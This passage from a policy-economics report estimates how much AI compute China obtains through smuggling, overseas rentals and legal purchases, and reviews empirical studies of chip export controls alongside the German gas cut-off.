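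*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, combines the CNAS figure for 2024 with its own simulation for 2025 and estimates a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares the three figures in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
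| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The first two rows give different figures for 2024, although both come from the CNAS model. ChinaTalk counted every chip as one H100, while the 103,000 figure was calculated with a third of them as older, weaker A100s. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s.

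The agreement between the estimates does not strongly confirm them, because they share methods and sources. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's work, and Epoch AI took its sellers-times-volume model from CNAS. All three also depend on a small number of news reports and indictments. A single indictment, in the Supermicro case, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30% from 240,000.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported only what it could document. In six months of Chinese procurement records, it found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. At the price of the Supermicro servers, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, those shipments come to roughly 760 H100-equivalents, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

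The C4ADS count is compatible with the larger estimates, because it includes only chips named in documents and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. It does show that detection rates differ between kinds of sources. Dividing the C4ADS shipments by a 25% detection rate would give about 3,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than some single orders in the news reports.

### Mirror statistics

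Mirror statistics compare the exporting country's customs records with the importing country's records of the same trade. If China records far more servers arriving from a country than that country records sending, some shipments may have left undeclared or under a false declaration.

Suppose, with invented figures, that China recorded $4 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, while Malaysia recorded only $1 billion of server exports to China. If the $3 billion difference were all AI servers, it would equal about 170,000 H100-equivalents at $17,700 each, or about 130,000 at the roughly $23,000 that buyers in China paid in mid-2025. That would be a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

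Customs records also differ for innocent reasons. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, and exporters usually don't. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. One customs office may classify goods as parts while another classifies them as servers. These factors normally explain gaps of several percent, or perhaps tens of percent in a small trade, but not a fourfold gap.

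The most important innocent cause is that China's customs office records where a product was made, while exporting countries' customs offices record where it is being sent. For example, a Taiwanese factory might sell $10 million of ordinary servers to a distributor in Malaysia, who legally resells them to China and declares everything.

| Route | Exporting country's record | China's record |
|---|---|---|
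| Taiwan to China | 0 | $10 million |
| Malaysia to China | $10 million | 0 |

Both pairs of records disagree by $10 million although nobody has hidden anything. Which country's figure is larger helps to show the cause. Taiwanese servers passing through Malaysia make Malaysia's figure larger than China's, so they can't explain a gap like the one in the invented example above, where China's figure is larger. Servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore or Hong Kong could explain it, because China would record them as Malaysian while Malaysia would record an export to Singapore or Hong Kong.

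Nanos and colleagues report a starker gap, with China recording 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. They call the public trade data "infallible", which is too strong, though they do explain that the two sides record trade differently. The ratio shows that most Taiwanese servers that reach China go through other countries. It is weak evidence of how many contain restricted chips, because the same customs code covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

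Nanos and colleagues have better evidence on prices. The servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average jumped in 2026. Eight H200s, the strongest Nvidia chips that BIS was willing to consider licensing, would cost about $216,000 at the Chinese price, so an average near $400,000 suggests that many of the servers hold newer chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the trade visible in public data at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the 2025 prices above, that would buy about 480,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, roughly equal to Epoch AI's median estimate for the previous two years combined.

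The claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China also draws on private data. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. If all the chips were B200s, which do more work per watt, the figure would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Both numbers are well above Epoch AI's median, but they cover a period ending almost a year later. Adding the 2026 trade figure to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives 1.1 to 1.3 million, so the claims are compatible.

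Part of SemiAnalysis's case comes from counting the chips that leave factories and packaging plants and subtracting those in data centres outside China. It finds too few in the data centres to account for the output. Compute accounts would require the same balancing of rows. The gap is small relative to the two totals, so a small percentage error in either total can change it greatly. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a 5% error in the count of chips installed outside China would amount to about 1 million, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

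Company accounts can mislead in the same way as customs data. Caijing, a Chinese business magazine, reported in August 2026 that Nvidia billed about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but that over 99% of the chips billed there went elsewhere. Nvidia says that a billing address is not a delivery address. Malaysia also had good reasons to import more servers, since contracted data centre capacity in the state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Many of those data centres have Chinese customers, who don't need to bring the chips into China.

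### Rented overseas compute

Until the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could, for the most part, legally rent chips abroad, so there are few indictments to count. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The organisation judged that Chinese companies probably also rented chips in the United States, but found much less information about this. People in the data centre business told Caijing that many Chinese companies had settled on training models abroad and serving users at home.

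ChinaTalk estimated China's rented overseas compute by adding up known projects. The largest is a cluster in Johor that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk added ranges for projects by Tencent and Alibaba and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then applied a multiplier to account for unreported rentals. The median estimate is about 1 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Rented overseas compute is the largest of the four sources of Chinese compute in ChinaTalk's count.

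| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Rented overseas compute | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 100% |

Two cross-checks give similar figures. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI companies need to train and serve their models, without counting chips. He also got 2.8 million, though he calls his method the less precise of the two, and the match could be chance. A reader of the first article pointed to an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official counted 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million total for the table's three sources inside China.

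The upper bound for rentals is much higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post, starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and subtracts those that went to China, to companies that don't rent them out, and to the leading American AI developers. The upper bound is the roughly 9 million that remain on the rental market, and the lower bound is 670,000. Better data from cloud companies would narrow this range, but when ChinaTalk asked the four large American providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, none would say.

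ChinaTalk also argued that Chinese companies probably can't use this compute for large training runs because the data centres are too far away. This seems wrong, because the chips in a training run exchange data inside one building or campus, and the developer only needs to send in the training data and take out the finished model. A reader made the same objection and suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. Carnegie's findings on Alibaba and ByteDance also point to a good deal of training abroad.

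In its October 2026 forecast, as reported by the Russian trade site ServerNews, IFP estimated China's rented overseas compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China's total compute would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, so rentals would grow from 22% to 32% of the total and account for more than 40% of the increase. IFP expected about 65% of the total to come from American-designed chips.

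### What the November rule may remove

IFP made its forecast before BIS began to require licences for chips going to large data centres that serve Chinese companies. If the rule stops all growth in rentals but leaves existing contracts alone, China's total at the end of 2027 falls 20%, from 8.8 million to 7.0 million H100-equivalents. If it ends rentals altogether, the total falls 32%, to 6.0 million. Rhodium Group projects a 50% drop, but for a package that also ends smuggling and H200 licences.

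Remarks by Tencent and Alibaba suggest that the rule puts existing contracts at risk. According to ABC News, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China now had less advanced compute, regardless of when they had started leasing. Alibaba said that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. Neither company quantified the effect.

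Several things could reduce the loss. The rule exempts recommender systems, and a Chinese company can still rent from data centres below the threshold. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A week before the rule, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described companies hurrying to reserve capacity. If those reservations hold, they work like a stockpile, and rentals late in 2026 would be a poor measure of normal demand.

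Some computing for Chinese AI doesn't appear in any of these counts. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, point out that American cloud companies run Chinese models for their own customers. At least 16 providers based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. DeepSeek neither owns nor rents the chips these providers use, but it would otherwise need its own accelerators for that work. A Chinese developer that publishes its models can therefore use more of its own compute for training. The November rule does not end this arrangement.

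Counts of smuggled and rented chips can also overlap. If some of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are in a Southeast Asian data centre that Chinese companies use remotely, an analyst who adds the two totals counts those chips twice.

### Putting evasion into a model

The trade models described earlier stop every banned chip at the border. To relax that, a modeller can add a second route with a higher price. A smuggler who loses some shipments has to recover the cost from those that arrive:

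price in China = (official price + extra handling cost) / (1 − chance of losing a shipment)

Epoch AI reports that buyers in China may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips. If smugglers compete and their handling costs are small, that premium implies they expect to lose a third to a half of their chips. The true losses are probably lower, because part of the premium covers handling and part is profit that smugglers can earn while chips are scarce.

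Buyers respond to the premium. The leak share is the number of smuggled chips as a fraction of those that Chinese companies would have bought at the official price with no ban. If demand has a constant price elasticity ε, meaning that a 1% higher price cuts purchases by ε%, then

leak share = (price in China / official price)^(−ε)

The table works this out with no handling costs.

| Chance of losing a shipment | Price relative to official | Leak share, ε = 1 | Leak share, ε = 2 |
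|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 80% | 64% |
| 33% | 1.5 | 67% | 44% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 4 | 25% | 6% |

Better enforcement raises the price of smuggled chips and lowers the leak share, the number of smuggled chips as a fraction of what Chinese companies would have bought without a ban. The leak share falls faster when buyers have good alternatives, such as Huawei's chips. At the reported premiums, it is between 25% and 67%. Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in 2025 then implies that Chinese companies would have bought between 0.7 and 1.9 million that year without a ban. The formula overstates the value of smuggled chips by treating them as equal to legal ones. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia won't service smuggled clusters, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

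Many calculations instead assume that a fixed share of banned chips, such as 30%, gets through whatever the policy, but the H20 episode suggests that the amount of smuggling depends on what buyers can get legally. After the United States restricted that chip in April 2025, the Financial Times found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale within about three months, which Epoch AI converts to 44,000 H100-equivalents. China had been buying H20s with about the same computing power every quarter. When the United States lifted the restriction in July, demand on the grey market seemed to fall. Much of the smuggling had begun before April, so this doesn't prove that smugglers replaced the H20s one for one.

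Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips in Malaysia will bid more for chips inside China. If smuggled chips replaced a quarter of IFP's 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents, the net loss in 2027 would be 2.1 million, or 24% of China's total instead of 32%. A model with separate elasticities for each route could calculate that shift, but nobody has measured those elasticities.

But enforcement may have tightened on both routes at once. Nanos and colleagues report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. If these measures hold, smugglers will have fewer chips to divert just as demand for them rises. The premium would then rise and the leak share would fall, so a model that carried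 the 2025 leak share into 2027 would overstate China's compute.

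## Trade and company data since the controls began

Legal trade leaves much better records than smuggling. Customs offices publish monthly export data by product, and companies report their sales, staff and research spending. Economists have used both sources to measure what changed after each tightening of the controls. These reduced-form studies don't assume elasticities, but their results depend on which goods or companies the researcher uses for comparison.

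### The before-and-after design

Suppose, with invented figures, that American exports of a controlled chip to China fall from $100 million a month to $70 million after a rule. World demand for the chip may have weakened in the same months, so a researcher also looks at its exports to other countries, which fall from $100 million to $90 million. China's economy may have slowed as well, so the researcher checks uncontrolled chips, whose exports fall from $100 million to $95 million for China and stay at $100 million for other countries. The estimated effect of the rule is then

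(0.70 / 0.90) / (0.95 / 1.00) = 0.82

or a fall of 18% instead of 30%. Economists call a comparison of two groups before and after a policy difference-in-differences. Using both other countries and other products, as here, makes it a triple difference.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, exports of the controlled chip to China would have moved in step with the comparison flows. Researchers test this with an event study, which estimates the effect separately for each month before and after the rule. The estimates for the months before the rule should be close to zero. The test can't detect other changes that coincide with the rule, such as a new Chinese subsidy for buying the same product.

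Company studies compare firms on the Entity List with unlisted ones. Because BIS adds firms every year, a simple regression also compares firms listed later with firms listed earlier, which may still be adjusting. Newer methods compare each listed firm only with firms that BIS has never listed or has not yet listed.

### Exports of chips and equipment

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the broadest trade study. It covers monthly exports of chips, wafers and equipment, in 32 customs codes, from the United States, the EU and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. Bonnet and colleagues estimated the combined effect of the four times the United States tightened its controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, when the October 2023 rules took effect. In the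 table, "n.s." marks estimates that they could not distinguish from zero.

| Exporter | Change in chip exports to China | Change in equipment exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −22% | +19% (n.s.) |
| All six others | 0% (n.s.) | +66% |
| EU | −8% (n.s.) | +139% |
| Japan | −16% | +65% |
| Singapore | +37% | +94% |
| Taiwan | −26% | −38% |
| South Korea | +17% (n.s.) | +24% (n.s.) |
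| Malaysia | +1% (n.s.) | +11% (n.s.) |

The American chip estimate is borderline, but a method that weights small and large trade flows equally gives a larger and clearer fall of 36%.

Most of the 66% rise in other exporters' equipment sales to China probably came from new Chinese demand, including purchases ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls, rather than from Chinese factories replacing American machines with European and Japanese ones. The rise is worth about $11.45 billion a year. *Collateral Damage*, a memo from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that American companies sold China $5.9 billion of equipment in 2023, down from $6.4 billion a year earlier. Even if American sales would otherwise have grown by 66%, the shortfall is about $4.7 billion, or 41% of what the other exporters gained.

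The design's main weakness is that it accounts for changes in China's overall demand for imports but not for a surge in demand for the specific machines the United States controlled. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for demand shifts within broader product groups, the estimated rise in equipment exports fell from 66% to 37%.

The controls may also have affected the trade flows used for comparison. Equipment exports from the same countries to Southeast Asia rose after the United States imposed its rules, perhaps because chipmakers expanded there or some machines went on to China. Treating Southeast Asia as a separate affected region raises the estimate for China from 66% to 73%.

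The rules also came too close together to separate their effects. In the event study, equipment exports show no unusual trend before a rule and grow strongly only about eight months after it. By June 2023, eight months after the October 2022 rule, Japan was about to tighten its own controls and the Netherlands had already announced new ones. Bonnet and colleagues attribute a 28% rise to the October 2022 rule and a 74% rise to the November 2023 rule, but some of the second rise may be a late response to the first rule. Their description of the November 2023 rules mistakenly includes the controls on HBM, which BIS issued in December 2024, after their data end.

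To compare the controls with tariffs, Bonnet and colleagues divide the fall in trade by an elasticity of 5, which makes the 22% fall in American chip exports equivalent to a 4.3% export tax. This figure can badly understate the restrictions AI companies face. The calculation would also give 4.3% if banned accelerators had made up 22% of the exports in these codes and were no longer exported at all, while other exports stayed the same.

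Other studies differ on how the controls affected American exports to China. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues compared American exports of controlled products to China and to other countries from 2017 to 2021, and found no evidence of the effect they expected. But a later paper by Hayakawa found that American exports of chips and equipment to China fell after October 2022.

### Korean memory chips

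Most countries' customs codes match only up to six digits, and at that level all memory chips share one code. In *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, Kim and Cho (2024) used South Korea's more detailed ten-digit codes, with monthly data from January 2018 to March 2024. They used a government portal to match these codes to American control categories, then compared controlled exports to China and Hong Kong with other Korean chip exports.

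After October 2022, controlled chip exports to China fell by 14% relative to the comparison group, and memory exports fell by 32%. The average price of the exported memory fell by 35%, but the quantity did not clearly change. Kim and Cho conclude that the controls pushed Korean companies toward selling China cheaper, less advanced memory.

That explanation is doubtful, because the October 2022 rule restricted processors and chipmaking equipment, and China could buy even HBM until December 2024. The controls could still have reduced memory sales indirectly, for example if Chinese companies built fewer AI servers. But the AI boom could produce the same result even if the controls had no effect. If Korean companies began selling more expensive HBM to customers elsewhere, the average price of their memory exports would rise outside China relative to the price in China. Kim and Cho's adjustment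 for price changes common to all destinations would not remove this difference.

Detailed codes did not solve the matching problem either. About 92% of Korean chip exports to China fall under some American control category, which leaves few products for comparison. Kim and Cho also could not find Korean codes for the two categories that BIS uses for AI chips and the computers containing them.

### AI hardware in customs data

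Bonnet and colleagues' 32 product codes leave out those that cover most AI hardware. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* tracks AI servers, accelerators and their parts through three product codes for computer equipment, which also cover ordinary servers and other computer parts. The table adds up that study's monthly import figures.

| Importer | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
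|---|---|---|---|
| China and Hong Kong | $66 billion | $98 billion | +48% |
| United States | $82 billion | $128 billion | +56% |
| All countries except China and Hong Kong | $212 billion | $295 billion | +39% |

A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the controls reduced China's imports by 6% if the United States is the comparison group, and raised them by 6% if all other countries are. Neither number is a credible estimate of the effect on accelerators, because the trade codes are too broad and Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's H20 in 2024.

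The gap is larger after BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025. China's imports in June and July 2025 were about the same as a year earlier, while other countries' imports rose by 44%, which implies a 31% loss. But China's imports had more than doubled to $18.7 billion in March, so buying ahead may account for part of the later weakness. American companies were also building data centres rapidly, which raised imports in the comparison group.

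Countries can record the same machine under different trade codes. In July 2025 the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the main server code, while Taiwan recorded only $3.9 billion of exports. The two countries' totals across the three codes were much closer, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion. A researcher who treated only one of these codes as controlled would get different results depending on which country's records they used.

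### American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses company data to measure what American suppliers lose when BIS restricts their Chinese customers. The study matches additions of Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two related BIS lists with records of who sells to whom. It then compares affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

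Affected suppliers dropped more Chinese customers, including ones that BIS had not listed. The number of unlisted Chinese customers they dropped rose by 50% to 75%, and they formed at least 60% fewer new relationships with Chinese companies. They did not find enough customers elsewhere to compensate. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, but capital spending did not clearly change.

Across 250 listing events and 156 suppliers, share prices fell within days by an average of 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a loss of about $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total. CSIS mistakenly presents the $130 billion as the market's response to the October 2022 chip rule, but the study covers list additions from 2010 to 2022 in many industries.

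The accounting estimates may be somewhat too high. When BIS listed a Chinese customer several times, Crosignani and colleagues kept the supplier only if its share price fell most after the first listing. This filter removed 17 of the 156 suppliers and probably favoured those with the largest losses. They report similar but noisier results without it.

The losses also date from before the AI chip shortage. A supplier that lost a Chinese customer in 2019 had to find another buyer, whereas Nvidia can now sell most of its newest accelerators elsewhere. Nvidia still loses money on products designed for China, as it did on unsold H20s.

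### Chinese companies

BIS has added more than 1,300 Chinese firms to the Entity List since 2013. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares listed with unlisted firms, using financial records of public and private companies from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on solvency, which suggests that listed firms shrink but don't usually go out of business.

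These effects are very large, but part of them may be an accounting shift, because a listed company can move its business into a new firm that BIS has not listed. The listed firm's revenue then falls even if the group's does not. Albertson and colleagues could not track such transfers systematically. The listed firms also come from many industries, so the averages are a poor guide to chipmakers such as SMIC, which have strong state support.

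The evidence on innovation is less consistent. Albertson and colleagues cite several papers that find more research and patenting after a listing. But in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) summarise their 2024 journal article, which found that companies in sanctioned sectors became less profitable and less innovative. Their customers suffered too, while companies that supplied the sanctioned sectors became more productive and produced more original patents.

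Han and colleagues identified suppliers and customers from patents by tracing which technology fields cite which others. They also used citations to measure how closely Chinese and American technologies are linked, treating the two as fully integrated if each country's patents cite the other's as often as their own. By this measure, integration grew steadily from 2000, while China's dependence on American technology peaked in about 2009 and then fell. That decline began long before the chip controls, so a study that used only data from 2022 onward could mistake it for their effect.

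The results changed as Han and colleagues extended their work. In an earlier VoxChina column, using data up to 2019, they found only moderate falls in patenting and efficiency among sanctioned sectors and no loss of market value. Their later data end in 2021, before the October 2022 rule.

An older American rule provides a better comparison group. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting exports to China in 77 product categories with possible military uses, then dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

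Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 90% relative to their earlier average, and imports from all countries fell by 55%, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the loss. The affected firms then spent 49% more on research and filed 41% more patent applications. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products filed more than four times as many related patent applications as before.

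The comparison isn't perfect, because BIS dropped products partly based on their military value and whether China could buy them elsewhere. Importers of the dropped products may therefore have had less reason to innovate even without the rule. Still, this is good evidence that export controls can push Chinese suppliers to do more research, and it agrees with Han and colleagues' finding for suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the BIS lists formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, which is a plausible mechanism.

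Patents don't measure whether the resulting products match the foreign ones. A Chinese toolmaker might file many patents on an etching machine that still ruins too many wafers. There is also no established way to convert the change in patenting into months of delay for AI developers, and the same is true of the estimate of Japanese factories leaving China.

### What AI developers train on

A more direct test is which chips Chinese AI developers use. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024.

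Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) is based on a May 2026 search of the documentation for the 4,000 most-downloaded AI models on the company's platform. Nvidia dominated the disclosed hardware, and Zhipu was the only notable developer that Hugging Face found using Huawei's Ascend chips for training.

These findings suggest that Chinese chips had replaced few Nvidia chips in training, but developers choose what to disclose. Companies that trained on smuggled chips or struggled with Huawei's have reason not to say so. Model documentation also rarely covers the chips used for inference, a task in which Chinese accelerators are more competitive. The continued use of Nvidia chips also does not mean that developers had as many as they wanted.

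### Checking the trade models

The trade models described earlier predict who gains and who loses from chip controls. The studies above allow a rough check.

| Prediction | Observed | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|
| American chip sales to China fall | Exports down 22–36% | Yes |
| Other countries sell China more chips | No average change, Taiwan down 26% | No |
| Other countries sell China more equipment | Exports up 66% | Yes |
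| American suppliers earn less and cut investment | Revenue down 8.6%, capital spending steady | Partly |
| Chinese makers of older chips sell more at home and earn less abroad | Capacity up, chip exports down 18% | Yes |

The American loss is smaller than most simulated bans imply. Funke and Wende simulated removing 50% or 80% of American chip varieties, and ITIF estimated a $77 billion loss from full decoupling, a hypothetical scenario it describes as much broader than the actual rules. The observed loss is closest to ITIF's case in which American companies lose a quarter of their Chinese sales, about $19 billion.

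The models are least accurate about chips from countries other than the United States. ITIF expected South Korean companies to gain the most and Taiwanese ones to gain $14 billion, and Ning and colleagues also found benefits for both. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell instead, probably because American rules also cover chips that TSMC makes with American technology. A model that lets allied suppliers replace American ones freely will therefore understate China's loss of chips.

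The models correctly predict that equipment purchases increase, but not by how much. They account for buyers replacing lost American machines, but not for buyers stocking up on years of supplies because more controls may be coming. Modelers should not use the 66% rise to measure how easily Chinese factories can switch suppliers, because much of it reflects the timing of their purchases.

ITIF also assumes that American companies cut research by about 18 cents for each dollar of lost sales. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading American and allied chip companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence of harm. Rising demand for AI chips could have hidden a modest loss, so this finding doesn't disprove ITIF's assumption.

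Funke and Wende's prediction for Chinese makers of older chips looks accurate, but the controls may explain little of those firms' growth. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese capacity for mature chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the world total. That expansion began eight years before the October 2022 rule. Bonnet and colleagues' estimate of an 18% fall in Chinese chip exports rests on a weaker design than their other results because it compares products but not destinations.

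CSIS also cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. This would be a large gain in market share, but Chinese AI developers could still have access to fewer chips. For example, if Chinese production stayed at 1 million accelerators a year while imports fell from 4 million to 1 million, the domestic share would rise from 20% to 50% and total supply would fall by 60%.

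## Evidence from sanctions on other goods and countries

Economists predicted the effects of several earlier cut-offs. Comparing those predictions with the outcomes provides a clearer test of the models than the chip controls yet allow, although none of the goods was an AI accelerator. The most useful cases are Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022, the export controls on Russia that began the same year, and Japan's 2019 restrictions on materials for South Korean chipmakers.

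A control may reduce trade in a product without much effect on the target's economy, or damage the economy without changing the government's policy or weakening its army. The American chip controls aim to limit the target's capability, the outcome researchers have measured least in all these cases.

### Germany without Russian gas

Before the invasion of Ukraine, Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia, and gas supplied more than a quarter of its energy. On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5% to 3%. They used Baqaee and Farhi's model of linked industries, with 30 industries in each of 40 countries. The model's largest estimated loss was 2.3%, which they rounded up to 3% to allow for effects the model left out.

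Trade unions and business associations funded other studies, which projected losses of 6% to 12%. Much of the public argument was about whether a gas shortage would spread through supply chains. Glassmakers need gas, drug companies need glass bottles, and hospitals need the drugs, so losing the gas might shut down every later stage. The head of the chemicals company BASF warned that a cut-off could destroy the whole economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

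This dispute was about the elasticity of substitution. If it is exactly zero, a 20% shortage of gas cuts output by 20%, however small its share of spending. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) calculates the loss from the same shortage with an elasticity of 0.05, which is still very low. Because gas makes up only about 1% of Germany's spending, output falls by 2.7%. With an elasticity of 1, it would fall by 0.2%.

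Russia then cut flows through the main pipeline to 40% of capacity in June 2022, later to 20%, and stopped them on 31 August. The table compares the forecasts with what happened. The forecasts of gas savings come from a second paper by Bachmann and colleagues, published in August 2022, and the savings cover July 2022 to March 2023.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, Bachmann and colleagues | 0.5–3% below the path without a cut-off | Up almost 2% in 2022, down 0.4% in the last quarter, then flat |
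| GDP, union and business studies | 6–12% below that path | As above |
| Gas saved by industry | 26% | 26% |
| Gas saved by households | 16% | 17% |
| Gas saved by power plants | 45% | 2% |
| Total gas saved | 25% | 20% |

The large forecasting error was in electricity. French nuclear plants produced less than usual and a drought reduced hydropower, so German power companies kept burning gas. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20%, but other industries barely shrank. Moll and colleagues found no sign of the cascades.

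Germany replaced most of the lost Russian gas with imports from other countries. The lost gas equalled 41% of Germany's usual consumption, and the extra imports equalled 33%, about half of which came from Norway. Companies also imported products that take a lot of gas to make. BASF cut ammonia production at its main German site and made more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper.

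The outcome rules out the 12% forecasts, because a loss that large would mean Germany had been on course to grow about 12% without the cutoff. It doesn't show whether the loss was 1% or 3%, because nobody can observe how the economy would have done with Russian gas. The rise in gas spending from about 1% to 4% of national expenditure is a better clue. Under Baqaee and Farhi's correction for changing shares, it implies a loss of about 1%. Moll and Schularick had helped write the forecast they were evaluating, but Tarek Hassan, who discussed their paper at the Brookings Institution, agreed that events had confirmed it.

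*Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (Hassan, 2023) adds that such forecasts assume governments leave price signals alone. Germany largely did. It paid each household a fixed sum based on 80% of its past gas consumption instead of capping the price, so a household still saved the full market price on every unit it did not use. A government that rations goods or caps prices might get a worse result from the same shortage.

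The real cut-off was also gentler than the one in the forecast, because Russian gas kept flowing into German storage for five more months. Moll and colleagues calculated that this made little difference, because without those deliveries storage would still have been about 25% full at the end of the winter, instead of 65%, even with no additional gas savings.

### Why AI chips are harder to replace than gas

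The German result depended on a small cost share and a modest final shortage, so it does not show that forecasts of severe harm from losing an input are usually wrong. The table applies the formula from the section on general equilibrium models to both factors. The 20% cost share is the one that section assumes for accelerators at a data centre company.

| Input's share of costs | Cut in supply | Output lost, elasticity 0.05 | Output lost, elasticity 0.5 |
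|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (gas in Germany) | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 36% | 1.0% |
| 20% (accelerators) | 20% | 13% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 46% | 17% |

At an elasticity of 0.05, a small cost share protects the economy from a 20% cut but not from a 50% one. Replacement imports mattered more for Germany than turning down the heating. Without them, its shortage would have been about 41%, and the formula would give a loss of 25%.

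Germany could replace Russian gas with Norwegian gas, which burns in the same boilers and which Norway was willing to sell. China has no comparable foreign supplier of advanced HBM or extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so Chinese companies have to wait for domestic suppliers to learn to make them, as CXMT is doing with HBM. However, China has more time to adjust than Germany had, because accelerators, unlike gas, are not used up.

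Chinese AI companies have been able to import a product instead of the scarce input needed to make it, as BASF did with ammonia. For example, a company can train a model on rented accelerators in Malaysia instead of importing the accelerators. No government tried to close that route in the gas crisis, but the November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close it.

Evidence on substitution in one part of the economy is also weak evidence about substitution in another. Moll and colleagues note that an economy can be flexible even when each production line is rigid, because buyers shift towards products that need less of the scarce input. Huawei did something similar with the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory for work that tolerates it. Such shifts help most when the output is a broad total such as industrial production. A developer trying to train one very large model has fewer ways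 to make such substitutions.

### Which exports to deny Russia

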